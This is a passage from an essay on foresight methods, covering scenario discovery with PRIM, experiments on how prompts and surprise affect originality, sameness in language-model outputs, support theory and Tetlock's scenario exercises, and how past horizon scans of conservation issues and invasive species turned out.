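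Bankes and his colleagues at RAND built a planning method on the second use. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) ask how to choose actions today that serve long-term interests, rather than what the long-term future will bring. According to RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, analysts run their models on hundreds to thousands of sets of assumptions to see how each plan performs. They look for a plan that does acceptably well under most of those assumptions, even if another plan would be best in the expected future. Lempert (2015) calls the computer a "prosthesis for the imagination" and lists applications to low-carbon technology, terrorism insurance and the Colorado River basin.

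Bryant (2009), in *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms*, describes scenario discovery as using algorithms to identify the plausible conditions that may lead to unacceptable results. The scenario is therefore an output of the analysis, a short description of the circumstances in which a policy fails.

Suppose a government plans to inspect every major new AI system after its release. Analysts build a simple model with three uncertain inputs: how fast AI capabilities double, how long an inspection takes, and how many systems companies release each year. They count the policy as a failure if a dangerous system stays in use for more than three months before inspectors find the danger. They run the model on 1,000 combinations of these inputs, and the policy fails in 100.

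They then look for a region that contains most of the failures and little else, and measure it in two ways:

Coverage = failures inside the region ÷ all failures

Density = failures inside the region ÷ all runs inside the region

| Region | Runs inside | Failures inside | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All combinations | 1,000 | 100 | 100% | 10% |
| Doubling in under 8 months, inspections over 3 months | 200 | 90 | 90% | 45% |
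| Doubling in under 5 months, inspections over 4 months | 80 | 60 | 60% | 75% |

The smaller region is more precise but misses 40 failures. Neither region limits the number of releases, which suggests this input matters less than the analysts may have expected. They could add a rule that delays new releases whenever inspections take more than three months, then run the model again to see what still goes wrong.

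The analysts chose the combinations to cover the range of each input, not to reflect how likely each combination is, so a density of 75% does not mean that the policy has a 75% chance of failing under those conditions.

Analysts often find the region with the patient rule induction method (PRIM), an algorithm that starts with a box containing all the runs. According to the documentation for TMIP-EMAT, a modelling tool for transport planners, PRIM tries cutting off a thin slice of the highest or lowest values of each input, keeps the cut that most raises the share of failures among the remaining runs, and repeats.

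A worked example in EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python* uses 882 runs, of which 89 are cases of interest. The first box PRIM finds has a density of 100% and a coverage of 51%, so it contains 45 runs, all of interest, and misses the other 44. It also limits six inputs at once, which is hard to explain to a minister. *A generalized many objective optimization approach for scenario discovery* (2018) warns that PRIM tends to overfit, meaning that it can fit a box's limits to chance patterns in the data. PRIM can also stop at a box that no single further cut would improve, even when a quite different box would be better. One remedy for overfitting is to reject boxes with limits that are not statistically significant.

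No algorithm can find a failure that the model does not represent. The climate models that Raskin and Swart criticised do not let damage slow the economy, so every run of one would show continued growth. Analysts can vary a model's structure as well as its numbers, and Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, emphasises using several models, but somebody still has to think of each structure. Analysts also set the range of each input, so they can reintroduce continuity bias by choosing ranges that feel reasonable.

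### Exploratory modelling for AI policy

Recent publications on AI recommend this kind of analysis more often than they carry it out. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) advises using forecasts to structure scenarios instead of planning around a single estimate, and warns against relying on "comfortable, seemingly probable futures". *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI* (2026) proposes generating tens of thousands of scenarios to test the plans of AI policy groups, though its author knew of nobody doing this for AI governance.

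The proposal compares the method to preparing for the board game Othello. A player who plans only for the opponent's most likely moves has no plan when the opponent does something else. A better-prepared player tests a general rule, such as keeping as many moves available as possible, on billions of simulated games. She finds that the rule fails in the endgame and prepares for that separately. But unlike the real world, Othello has fixed rules that a computer can represent completely.

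The author and friends had spent years debating whether anyone could keep a dangerous AI confined. In 2016 they learned of OpenAI, a company that, as the author saw it, did not intend to try. A model of how well confinement works would not have produced this outcome in any run unless somebody had included the possibility that a developer would not try. The author also recognises that if many policy groups adapt the same model, they may all fail together when something happens that the model leaves out.

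*Systems dynamics model for pausing AI* (2026), by a team at that year's AI Safety Camp, a research programme, links AI capabilities, public harm and regulation in feedback loops. A smaller version models a self-reinforcing process, such as AI development. In this version, society adds new limits in response to the gap between AI's capacity and the existing limits on it. Growth levels off only if this response is faster than the acceleration of capacity. If the two rates are equal, capacity grows in a straight line, and if the response is slower, it grows exponentially. The starting level changes the timing but not the shape of the curve.

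The main model is less suited to finding strange futures. It measures capability from 0 to 1, where 1 is full artificial general intelligence, and the team acknowledges that many of the model's assumptions break down at that point. The model also replaces sudden incidents with a smooth average rate. The team had not yet varied the inputs systematically, so it could not show which combinations of inputs cause a policy to fail.

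The team also decided to reconsider the logic behind any implausible outcome the model gave, because so many of the causal claims are uncertain. This catches mistakes, but it also brings back the plausibility filter that derivation is supposed to avoid, since the modellers may "correct" a surprising result that was right. They could instead record each implausible run, trace it to the assumption that produced it, and change the model only if they have an independent reason to doubt that assumption.

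## Whether forced novelty escapes the present

Hanson and the exploratory modellers reach strange futures by reasoning. Advocates of ridiculous ideas and designers of card games expect an instruction or a random prompt to get people away from the familiar more quickly. Psychologists have tested that expectation, though mostly by asking people to invent simpler things than futures, such as imaginary animals or new uses for a mug.

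### Aliens with eyes and legs

Thomas Ward (1994) asked people to invent animals for a distant planet. Their creatures tended to have eyes, legs and two matching sides, even when he told people to use their wildest imagination. Ward called this structured imagination: people build new examples from what they know about existing ones. He also found it in science-fiction writers, so practice at inventing worlds doesn't seem to remove the habit.

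Ward's explanation is that people save effort when inventing by starting from the first example that comes to mind. If they hear that the animal has feathers, they start from birds. In a related experiment, people gave extraterrestrials a more human form when the creatures had to have a trait people consider central to being human, such as intelligence. A workshop group that has to imagine a highly intelligent machine may similarly give it human motives.

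Ward and Sifonis (1997), in *Task Demands and Generative Thinking*, compared three instructions given to 105 college students. One group simply invented alien animals, and a second had to make them as wildly different from Earth animals as possible. Both groups were equally likely to produce symmetrical creatures with ordinary senses and limbs, but the second group varied the details more, especially the number of sense organs and limbs.

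Ward and Sifonis first asked the third group to imagine things that might live on another planet, without asking for drawings or animals. These students were significantly more likely to leave out the ordinary senses and limbs, although 75% still included them. Removing the word "animal" therefore changed the basic design more than asking for wildness did. A planner could try the same with scenarios by replacing "Describe a very strange company in 2040", which invites people to start from a company, with "How might people get goods made and delivered in 2040?"

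Students who invented fruit for another planet also responded differently depending on how their instructions were worded. Of the 203 students, 103 received no special instructions, and two groups of 50 each received a different set. Judges rated originality from 1 to 7.

| Instruction | Students who said they started from a familiar example | Average originality |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 2.57 |
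| Be as creative as you can | 62% | 3.12 |
| Use your wildest imagination and don't feel bound by fruit on Earth | 48% | 3.16 |

Asking students to be creative raised originality but did not significantly reduce the share who started from a familiar fruit. Telling students not to feel bound by Earth did reduce that share, but nearly half still started from a familiar fruit, and the average score stayed well below the middle of the scale.

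*The Role of Imagination in Exemplar Generation* raises the objection that such tasks themselves bring familiar examples to mind. Its participants saw a set of abstract shapes and had to invent another member, so they had no familiar name to guide them. The objection fits what happened when Ward and Sifonis dropped the word "animal". These experiments measure how far people depart from what they know, but not whether they were right to. Familiar features are not always mistakes. An animal that moves around probably needs some way to sense its surroundings, and a town in 2040 will probably still need water.

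### Random and distant prompts

Random prompts should help with this problem, since they give people a starting point they did not choose. Malthouse, Russell and colleagues (2021), in *The influence of exposure to randomness on lateral thinking*, tested the idea on 592 people in Britain. Participants did a task, summarised four random Wikipedia pages on subjects such as a species of moth or a professional cyclist, and then returned to the task. A control group did mental arithmetic instead of summarising pages.

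In the first of three studies, 214 people forecast deaths from COVID-19 and British unemployment. Neither the random pages nor a third treatment, in which people considered why their first estimates might be wrong, made revised forecasts significantly more accurate than the control group's. Participants also gave a range for each forecast that they were 90% sure contained the true value. Only 41%, 79% and 15% of the ranges for the three topics contained it before the treatments, and 38%, 72% and 20% did afterwards. No treatment eliminated the overconfidence. This matters for foresight because a range that is too narrow is a numerical form of continuity bias.

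In the second study, which is closer to a scenario exercise, 263 people had three minutes to list ways society might change after the pandemic, and another three minutes after the random pages or the arithmetic. Judges counted the distinct predictions and rated how unusual they were. The third study used ideas about public policy. Across the three studies, Malthouse and colleagues found that the random pages did not improve performance and often significantly impaired it. They concluded that random material may help only if it is related to the task.

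The participants could ignore the moth, whereas players of The Thing from the Future must use the cards they are dealt. The result is evidence against the claim that any random interruption makes people think more freely, but it is weaker evidence about games that force players to connect the prompt to an answer.

Some theories of creativity hold that the best ideas connect distant concepts. In *Semantically Far Inspirations Considered Harmful?*, Chan, Siangliulue and colleagues (2017) describe a physicist who regularly drew pairs of facts from a fishbowl to look for useful combinations. To test the theory, they asked 245 people recruited online to think up themed weddings. Software suggested themes and props that were either close to each person's latest idea or far from it. For a football wedding, the close themes included "season" and the distant ones "toga" and "hula".

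People who always received distant suggestions produced ideas more slowly than people who received none, and their ideas were not significantly more varied or novel, and if anything were slightly less novel. Distant suggestions that arrived while ideas were still flowing also made people more likely to get stuck. Chan and colleagues favour the theory that distant material helps only after people have exhausted a line of thought. A facilitator who accepts this would let a group run out of its own ideas before dealing any cards. The wedding suggestions were single words and short phrases, so the experiment did not test developed analogies, such as comparing a bank run with an epidemic.

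Surprise itself did not lead to more original ideas in experiments by Ross, Agnoli and Glăveanu (2025), reported in *Incongruent Objects Are Surprising But Do Not Inspire More Original Ideas*. In the first experiment, 117 people saw pictures of objects in ordinary or odd places, from a mug on a kitchen counter to a bicycle helmet floating in a kitchen. They rated how surprising each placement was, then had 90 seconds to list original uses for the object. Average surprise rose from 1.65 out of 10 for the ordinary pictures to 8.80 for the oddest, while average originality was almost the same, at 2.74 and 2.72. Allowing for other factors, the placement explained about 48% of the variation in surprise and less than 1% of the variation in originality.

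Three more experiments, which brought the total to 964 people, had the same outcome. One used pictures of people handling the wrong object, such as a bowler with a cabbage. Ross and colleagues suggest that people may need to make sense of a surprise, or care about it, before it changes their ideas. They cite an experiment by Ritter and colleagues in which people experienced events that broke the laws of physics, including a suitcase that shrank as they approached it. Afterwards they listed uses from more categories, but Ritter and colleagues did not report how original the uses were.

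Workshop leaders who defend requiring strange scenarios can fairly point out that their participants spend an hour explaining an absurd future instead of glancing at a cabbage. But if the explaining is what helps, facilitators should leave plenty of time for it, and a game that rewards the funniest answer may move on too soon.

### Prompts that helped

Chance can help when it rearranges material that already belongs to the task. In one experiment, people had two minutes to find words in seven letter tiles. They did best when the tiles moved into a random order, second best when they could move the tiles themselves, and worst when the tiles stayed fixed. Every letter could be part of an answer, whereas a randomly chosen page about a moth may contain nothing relevant to the task.

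The examples people see also affect how original their ideas are. People who saw rare uses for a wooden ruler then suggested more original uses than people who saw common ones. But more vivid prompts don't always lead to more original ideas. Witczak, Bromberek-Dyzman and colleagues (2024) found that people who saw an object's name over a picture of it listed more uses than people who saw only the name, but their uses were less original and less varied. Illustrated cards may have the same effect, although the experiment did not involve games.

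The effect of constraints seems to depend on what they rule out. When students had to design tools for creatures without arms, legs or other appendages, they were no less likely to start from familiar tools. They apparently spent their effort adapting a hammer or a saw to the creature instead of looking for another starting point. Banning the first example that comes to mind might work better. If everybody in a workshop pictures a robot, the facilitator can ask for a scenario about advanced AI with no robots in it, though people may move on to the second example they think of.

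Most of these experiments scored only originality. Simonton (2022), in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, defines creativity as the product of originality, utility and surprise. If each is scored from 0 to 1, an absurd idea with 0.9 for originality, 0.9 for surprise and 0.1 for utility gets 0.081, while an idea with 0.5 for all three gets 0.125. An idea with no utility gets zero. A planner may not accept the exact formula, but it shows why a rise in originality alone doesn't justify a workshop.

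The best evidence of a gain in quality comes from a prompt that is unusual but not absurd. *Unintentional Outcomes as a Catalyst for Brainstorming* (Reich, Fulmer and Herd, 2026) reports a field experiment with marketing and sales employees at a sweet manufacturer, along with four laboratory studies. People who first reflected on unintentional outcomes produced more and better ideas. Unintended outcomes have causes, so reflecting on them may direct attention towards ways that things can really go differently. A foresight team could adapt the prompt by starting with technologies that people ended up using in ways their inventors never planned.

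### Language models as idea generators

Teams can now ask a language model for strange ideas instead of asking each other. *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?* (2025) cites Doshi and Hauser's 2024 finding that stories written with help from ChatGPT were more alike than stories people wrote on their own. Using several models probably wouldn't solve this. In *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) gave standard creativity tests to people and to a broad set of models, and found that different models' answers were much more alike than different people's.

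Jiang and colleagues called such sameness an "Artificial Hivemind" in 2025. In their best-known example, 25 models asked for a metaphor involving time seemed to give just two main answers, a river and a weaver. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, put almost the same request to 15 newer models, 50 times each. The river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers and the weaver in 13.6%, and there were many rare comparisons. The answers were still highly concentrated, though they did not form two clusters. Time was among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, so the example exaggerates the problem.

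They also object to the way sameness was measured by Jiang and colleagues, who used software to score how similar two texts are in meaning. Scores close to 1 mean the texts are very similar, and the study treated scores above 0.8 as a sign of convergence. Its comparison was with answers to unrelated questions, which typically score about 0.11. But two answers to the same question score about 0.7 even when they contain different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, and between 20% and 32% of such pairs exceed 0.8. At least 61% of the original pairs did, so the excess is real but smaller than the first comparison implied.

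Schaeffer and colleagues add that Jiang and colleagues had no human answers to compare with, and that people have long described time as a river. Wenger and Kenett did compare models with people, so their result is stronger evidence that models are unusually alike.

Prompts can make the answers less alike, but perhaps only superficially. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of the prompt. One told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery, and another told it to work out what most language models would write and then do something different. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that a labelling model could classify. Yet the effective number of ideas (the number of equally common ideas that would give the same spread) rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, not a significant change. The share of answers that the labelling model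 could not classify also roughly doubled, so some new ideas may have gone uncounted.

Ward and Sifonis found something similar when they asked students for wildly different animals. The animals varied more, but there was less sign of a new basic body plan.

In *IDEAFix*, Carichon, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of prompts. They gave five models 81 design problems, such as buying a train ticket online, with up to 25 prompts for each version of a problem. Some prompts followed established creativity methods, including scenario building. Short prompts that asked for "wild" or "absurd" ideas tended to produce more novel answers than prompts that took the model through an elaborate method. Adding a surprising adjective to the problem also raised novelty, but made the ideas within each list less varied.

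The ideas remained similar across models and leaned heavily towards digital technology. Carichon and colleagues did not measure usefulness, and they defined novelty as distance from the answers to plain prompts. An unusual prompt can increase that distance by changing the wording of an answer, without producing a better idea. The five models are no longer among the strongest, so newer ones may respond differently.

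A foresight team can work around some of this. It can select the prompt with a random-number generator instead of relying on the model to make a random choice, and have people write down their ideas before they see the model's output. If three models produce the same strange future, the team should not count them as three independent sources.

### A direct test on futures

All of these results may not fully apply to scenario work. The human tasks usually took minutes, and most participants were students or people recruited online. Professional experience may not remove the problem, because design engineers have also copied features of example products after researchers told them not to. But planners can spend days on a scenario, check facts and argue with colleagues, and a poor first idea may lead them to a good one, which an experiment that ends after the first idea would miss.

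None of the experiments above randomly assigned experts to build scenarios with or without a required absurd element. The second study by Malthouse and colleagues is closest in subject because participants had to predict social change, but they were not experts and the random pages were optional. In Derbyshire's experiment on the word "surprising", participants gave numbers rather than descriptions of futures. A company or ministry may have run a suitable trial without publishing it.

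Such a trial could use grid engineers and energy officials who have to decide how much control to give an AI system over a country's electricity. Researchers would assign them at random to one of three conditions, with the same briefing and the same amount of time:

- one set builds scenarios in the usual way;
- another must also answer the question "What are we taking for granted?";
- the last must include an absurd statement drawn by lot, such as "customers pay the system to cause blackouts".

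Without the direct question, a good result for the absurd statement might only show that planners benefit from any reminder to question their assumptions.

Before the sessions, the researchers would list features of the present system, such as human operators who can override a computer. They would later count how many survive in each scenario, the equivalent of counting an alien's eyes and legs. Judges would also rate whether each new idea bears on the decision and has a causal path that somebody can check. They should not know which condition an idea came from, but a detail such as a blackout that customers paid for would reveal it. An editor could therefore rewrite every idea in plain terms first. If nothing remains after the rewriting, the absurd element contributed no idea. The absurd statement about the blackout might become "some traders profit from shortages and learn how to trigger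 them", which an energy regulator could investigate.

The main obstacle is the number of experts required. Suppose the absurd statement raises the judges' scores by half a standard deviation, a medium-sized effect. By the usual calculation, researchers need about 64 independent results in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting it. A group that works together produces one result, so three conditions with groups of five would take 960 experts. If the experts worked alone, 192 would be enough, but the trial would leave out the discussion that many facilitators consider essential.

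## Whether imagining a strange event inflates its probability

When an absurd prompt gives a team a useful idea, someone still has to judge how likely the event is. A team that spends an afternoon describing a blackout caused by AI may then rate the risk higher because they had previously overlooked it, or only because the blackout is now easy to picture. Psychologists have found evidence for both explanations.

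### Support theory

In *Support Theory* (1994), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler explained why people give the same event different probabilities when it is described differently. They proposed that each description has a certain amount of support in a person's mind, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of A rather than B is then:

P(A, B) = s(A) ÷ (s(A) + s(B))

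Here s stands for support. Someone who finds the case for A three times as strong as the case for B gives A a probability of 75%.

Support depends partly on "unpacking", or replacing a general description with a list of the forms it covers. The list tends to get more support than the general description because it reminds people of possibilities they had forgotten and draws attention to the rest.

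Suppose a civil servant has to judge whether some AI disruption will shut a public service for a week by 2035. The first such shutdown could come from an attack by AI agents, the failure of a model that many services share, a court order to switch a system off, or anything else involving AI. The support values in the table are invented.

| How the question is put | Support for | Support against | Judged probability |
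|---|---|---|---|
| Will some AI disruption do this? | 2 | 8 | 20% |
| Will one of these four forms do it? | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| Will this form do it first? (asked once for each form) | 1 | 9 | 10% each, 40% in total |
| Will some AI disruption do this, or will backups, manual working or slow adoption prevent it? | 2 | 12 | 14% |

The first three rows describe the same event, so a consistent person would give the same total in each. In the last row, unpacking the alternative lowers the probability. Tversky and Koehler confirmed in experiments that unpacking can shift a probability in either direction. They also found that when people consider only two possibilities, their probabilities for the two add up to 100%. A team that only asks whether something will happen therefore can't tell from the total that the wording has affected its answer.

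If a set of answers is inconsistent, at least one must be wrong, but the inconsistency doesn't show which. In one of the experiments, people estimated a 58% chance that a randomly chosen American death had a natural cause. When they judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their estimates added up to 73%. More than nine in ten American deaths at the time had natural causes, so unpacking brought the total closer to the truth. But unpacking unnatural deaths into accidents, murder and other causes also raised the estimate for those deaths, which was already far too high.

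### Branches missing from a list

Engineers use fault trees to trace a failure back to its possible causes, with each type of cause on its own branch. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, gave people a tree for a car that fails to start. The full version had six named branches, including the battery, the fuel system and vandalism, and a seventh for all other problems. Participants imagined 100 such failures and estimated how many belonged to each branch.

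Students who saw the full tree attributed 7.8% of cases to "all other problems". Another group saw a tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition system and vandalism, to which the first group had attributed a total of 39%. Those cases belonged under "all other problems", so its share should have risen to 46.8%, but the second group gave it only 14%. Experienced mechanics also attributed too few cases to "all other problems" when the tree was incomplete, so knowing about cars didn't prevent the error.

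This is the best experimental argument for catalogues of wild cards. A planner who reads a list of twenty risks with "other" at the bottom will probably assign "other" too little probability. Leaving strange events off the list because they seem implausible makes that mistake more serious.

Fischhoff and colleagues found that people gave a branch of a fault tree more weight when it was split into two branches, but adding detail to the tree made little difference. A facilitator may therefore distort estimates more by splitting one danger across three lines of the rating form than by describing it at length.

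*Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) tested three explanations for why people underestimate "all other problems". People may be unable to think of the missing causes, be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or assume that whoever drew the tree included everything important. The remedy depends on the explanation. A warning that the tree is incomplete could correct misplaced trust in its author, but it would not help someone who cannot think of other causes.

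### Imagining one outcome

Imagining an event can change how likely it seems. Before the 1976 American presidential election, Carroll asked 97 students to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning (*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, 1978). Those who imagined Carter winning thought his victory was more likely than the others did.

A second experiment, with 93 students, gave less clear results. It concerned a college football team that had previously won the championship. Students who imagined the team having a good season were more likely than those who imagined a bad one to predict that it would be invited to a major end-of-season game, but their predictions of its season record showed no such effect.

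Earlier researchers had thought that explaining a hypothetical event makes it seem more likely because people invent causes for it. Carroll asked some students to explain the outcome as well as imagine it, and their predictions did not differ from those of students who only imagined it. Carroll attributed the effect to availability, the tendency to judge an event more likely when it comes to mind easily. If that is right, a workshop can inflate participants' probability estimates without producing any causal argument. Asking participants for a causal path would still help other people check the scenario, but it might not undo the effect of imagining it.

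Many wild cards are harder to picture than a victory for a major party's candidate. In 1985 the psychologist Steven Sherman and colleagues asked students to imagine catching an illness. Imagining it made the illness seem more likely when the symptoms were concrete, such as headaches and aching muscles, but less likely when they were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver. A group that struggles to describe an absurd future may likewise become more convinced that it cannot happen. A polished short story or film could have the opposite effect, because someone else has already done the difficult imagining.

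### Tetlock's scenario exercises

The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested scenario work on experts and compared their forecasts with what happened. His book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reports almost 20 years of forecasts about politics and economics. Tetlock placed experts on a scale from "foxes", who combine many ideas and revise them readily, to "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything. Foxes were generally better forecasters. For example, when foxes called events 10% likely, the share that happened was closer to 10% than it was for hedgehogs.

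In one exercise, experts gave probabilities for the basic outcomes of whether Canada would break up. They then considered many narrower scenarios, which combined election results for the separatist party, the result of a referendum on Quebec's independence, economic downturns and the level of hostility. According to Jason Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, the probabilities added up to 1.0 on average, as they should, before the experts considered these scenarios, and to 1.58 afterwards. Among foxes, the later total was 2.09.

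Tetlock ran a similar exercise on the Japanese economy. Bryan Caplan, who described both exercises on Econlib (2006), notes that experts raised their probabilities for events that did not happen, and that foxes who specialised in the topic were the most affected. These foxes were probably willing to consider each path and knew enough to find it convincing. Hedgehogs tended to dismiss whatever didn't fit their theory, which usually made their forecasts worse but here made them less prone to this error.

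Scenario consultants often finish such exercises by having people adjust their probabilities to add up to one. When Tetlock did the same, the foxes did not return to their original forecasts. Collins reports that their adjusted forecasts were only about as accurate as the hedgehogs'.

Rescaling probabilities to total 100% can still leave a forecast worse than it was before the branching. In an invented example, an expert first gives Canada an 85% chance of staying together and a 15% chance of breaking up. After the branching, her probabilities add up to 80% for all the paths in which it stays together and 78% for all those in which it breaks up. The total is 158%, so she divides everything by 1.58 to bring it back to 100%. Staying together now has a 51% chance and breaking up has 49%. Her probability of a break-up has more than tripled without any new evidence.

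Caplan concluded that scenario consultants are too confident in their method, which they offer as a cure for overconfidence. The evidence is narrow, since it covers two subjects and the events whose estimated probabilities rose did not occur. Quebec rejected independence in 1995 by only about one percentage point, and a slightly different vote might have made the experts who had raised their estimates look far-sighted. The exercises also tested the accuracy of probabilities, which some planners, including Shell's, deliberately do not produce. The results are a serious problem for anyone who writes strange scenarios and then ranks them by likelihood.

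### When each error is larger

People in the two studies had different tasks. Those who judged the fault tree divided 100 cases among its branches, so any cases they failed to give to "all other problems" went to the listed branches. Neglecting the missing causes and overrating the listed ones were therefore the same mistake. When Tetlock's experts considered the branches, their probabilities did not have to total 100%, so one could rise without another falling.

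Neglect is therefore likely to be the larger error when a list is short and everybody treats "other" as whatever is left over, while inflation is likely to be larger when people rate the items on a long list one at a time. Inflation gets worse if the list is one-sided, with thirty ways for a system to fail and a single line for its continuing to work.

Unpacking tends to raise estimates whether they were too low or too high, as it did with natural and unnatural deaths, so its effect on accuracy depends on the true probability. An organisation that has never thought about AI failures may have put their combined probability far too low, and a list of specific failures could improve that estimate. But each failure on the list may be so improbable that almost any rating is too high. On a scale of whole percentages, the lowest rating above zero is 1%, which is ten times too high for an event with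 a 1 in 1,000 chance.

### Getting a usable estimate

One remedy is to separate inventing futures from estimating their probabilities. The civil servant's department could ask everyone to write down a probability for the general question before the workshop. Participants would then invent as many shutdowns as they like without rating them. A week later, colleagues who did not attend would estimate the probabilities, using one plain sentence about each future instead of the story or the poster.

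This reduces the effect of vividness, but the estimators would still be reading a list, so the department also has to control how they divide the total. In the invented example, they might give 80% to no AI shutdown and 10% to each of the four forms, which adds up to 120%. If they divide everything by 1.2 to bring the total to 100%, the four forms together get 33%. They could instead settle on 20% for any AI shutdown first and then divide it among the four forms, which gives an average of 5% each.

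Both results add up to 100%, and neither is automatically right. The difference between 20% and 33% should prompt the department to discuss what the list revealed. It should keep the lower figure unless someone can name a new fact that gives a reason to raise it, such as nine hospitals depending on the same model. It can also check the lower figure against how often public services have closed for a week because of any computer failure. Collins similarly concludes from Tetlock's data that forecasters who know how often each outcome usually occurs should predict the most common one.

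Probabilities have to add up to 100% only if the outcomes exclude each other and cover every case. A pandemic and a collapse of the internet could happen in the same decade, so the probabilities on a long list of wild cards can correctly add up to more than 100%. The chance that at least one event on a list happens cannot be lower than the largest single probability or higher than the sum. For four events with a 10% chance each, it is between 10% and 40%, and if the events are independent it is 34%.

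The department should unpack both sides in similar detail. If it lists four ways for a service to close, it should also list ways for it to stay open, such as manual working, a second supplier or a delayed launch. It could also ask how many of 100 similar services would close, because *Support Theory* reports that totals are less inflated for frequencies than for probabilities. Asking for frequencies does not eliminate neglect, since the people who judged the fault tree were already thinking in cases out of 100.

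An organisation can use its own records to correct the neglect of "other". If 6 of its last 20 serious disruptions had causes that were not on its risk register, it could start by assigning 30% of future disruptions to "other" and dividing the remaining 70% among the named causes. Twenty cases is a small sample, but it is better evidence than whatever percentage is left after people have rated everything else.

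Averaging several people's estimates reduces only the errors that differ between them. Tetlock's hedgehogs made extreme mistakes in different directions, and Collins reports that their average forecast was about as accurate as the foxes' average forecast. But if everyone has seen the same vivid presentation, their estimates will probably all be too high, and so will the average.

Training may help people avoid some of these mistakes. *Better forecasting*, by Collins, describes the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting research programme that Tetlock helped lead. Participants received less than an hour of training a year, in either probabilistic reasoning or scenario development. The scenario course taught them to make the probabilities of all options add up to 100%, explore their assumptions, identify what drives events, and consider best and worst cases. Collins says there is limited evidence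 that training people to overcome their biases improves their decisions, and calls the project a rare exception. Because the course taught several skills together, its success does not show how much making probabilities add up to 100% contributed.

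## How past lists and scans turned out

Some lists of wild cards and weak signals are now old enough to compare with what happened. Few people have made the comparison, and most of them were assessing their own work.

### Scoring a list fairly

Suppose a ministry finds a list of 20 wild cards from 2010 and sees that 5 of them have happened. This 25% hit rate doesn't measure what the list missed. If the ministry counts ten major surprises since 2010 and only three were on the list, the list covered 30% of them. A longer list will usually cover more surprises but have a lower hit rate, so the ministry needs both figures.

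Vague entries make a list look more successful. "Technology disrupts employment", for example, would have come true in any decade since 1800. Before checking an entry, an assessor can write down what would have shown it to be wrong, and by what date, and give the entry no credit if nobody can say.

The ministry also has to compare the experts' list with an uninformed one. Someone with no training in foresight could copy 20 kinds of disaster from a history of the twentieth century, such as a banking crisis, an epidemic and a large earthquake. If four of those have happened since 2010, the experts' five hits are weak evidence for their method.

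Hiltunen's 2006 article in the *Journal of Futures Studies* found that some supposed wild cards were really gradual changes, which further complicates the scoring. Someone who lists a change that has been under way for twenty years has usefully noticed what others overlooked, but has not foreseen a sudden change. Missing a gradual change is also a worse failure than missing a sudden one, because people had longer to see it.

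### Fifteen conservation topics ten years later

In 2006 President George W. Bush announced a programme to promote biofuels, and the European Union adopted similar policies. Conservationists had not discussed what biofuel crops might do to the environment. Sutherland and Ockendon (2019), in *Conservation issues on the horizon*, suggest that conservationists could have foreseen the problem if they had been looking. This oversight prompted the ecologist William Sutherland and his colleagues to start an annual horizon scan in 2009.

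*Ten Years On* (Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues, 2019) traced the first scan's 15 topics through the scientific literature and the news. Five had attracted wide attention and had widespread effects, including microplastic pollution, synthetic meat and mobile sensors that monitor the environment. Six had moderate effects, one had little effect, and three had not emerged. Sutherland and Ockendon say that one topic, changes in denitrifying bacteria (which turn nitrogen compounds in soil and water into gas), had not grown in importance.

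Eleven out of 15 is a good score for topics that few conservationists knew about, but it partly reflects how much attention the topics received. Synthetic meat is among the five most successful topics, although nobody sold meat grown from animal cells until Singapore approved it in 2020. The researchers were also reviewing their own project. A review of a scan's own topics can't count the issues the scan missed, and it doesn't show how 15 topics picked from a conservation magazine would have scored. Microplastics fit Hiltunen's description of a gradual change, since they had been building up in the sea for decades.

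The review also looked at 12 conservation organisations. The share of them working on a topic rose for nine of the 15 topics and fell for six, but this does not show that the scan influenced anyone. *Ten Years On* found little evidence that participants' expertise determined which topics they chose, so specialists were apparently not just nominating their own subjects. But Sutherland and Ockendon say they struggled to find people with a good grasp of new technologies, and a panel without them may miss technological surprises.

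In *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2025*, Sutherland, Brotherton and colleagues report that many issues identified ten years earlier did become more important. They expect some issues not to develop as predicted, because scans are meant to let people act early. Mongabay's *15 forces that could reshape conservation in the next 10 years* (2025) gives the example of unregulated fishing in the central Arctic, which the 2016 scan identified and international agreements partly averted.

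This argument needs a limit, because a scan could never fail if issues that grew counted as evidence of foresight and issues that faded counted as evidence of prevention. The Arctic entry deserves some credit because people can point to the agreements. Anyone who claims the same credit for denitrifying bacteria should have to name the action that stopped the problem.

The scan's annual budget is £9,000, and Sutherland and Ockendon say they often spend less, so it doesn't have to achieve much to be worth running.

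### Ninety-two invading species

Biologists have done a more complete count for species that people bring to new countries, where some harm native wildlife. In 2013 a group of experts considered 591 species not yet established in Great Britain and listed 92 that might arrive within ten years, settle and do damage. Peyton, Rorke and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the success of a horizon scanning approach in predicting invasive non-native species arrival*, checked which had arrived by the end of 2022.

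| Rank in 2013 | Species listed | Arrived | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| 11–20 | 10 | 3 | 30% |
| 21–30 | 10 | 4 | 40% |
| 31–92 | 62 | 15 | 24% |
| All | 92 | 31 | 34% |

Another 112 non-native species arrived that were not on the list, so the list covered 31 of 143 arrivals, or 22%. This figure understates the list's success because the experts left out species they considered harmless. In a quick review, Peyton and colleagues judged that 24 of the 112 may do harm and were unsure about 22 more. The list covered 56% of the potentially harmful arrivals if only the 24 are counted, and 40% if the 22 are included.

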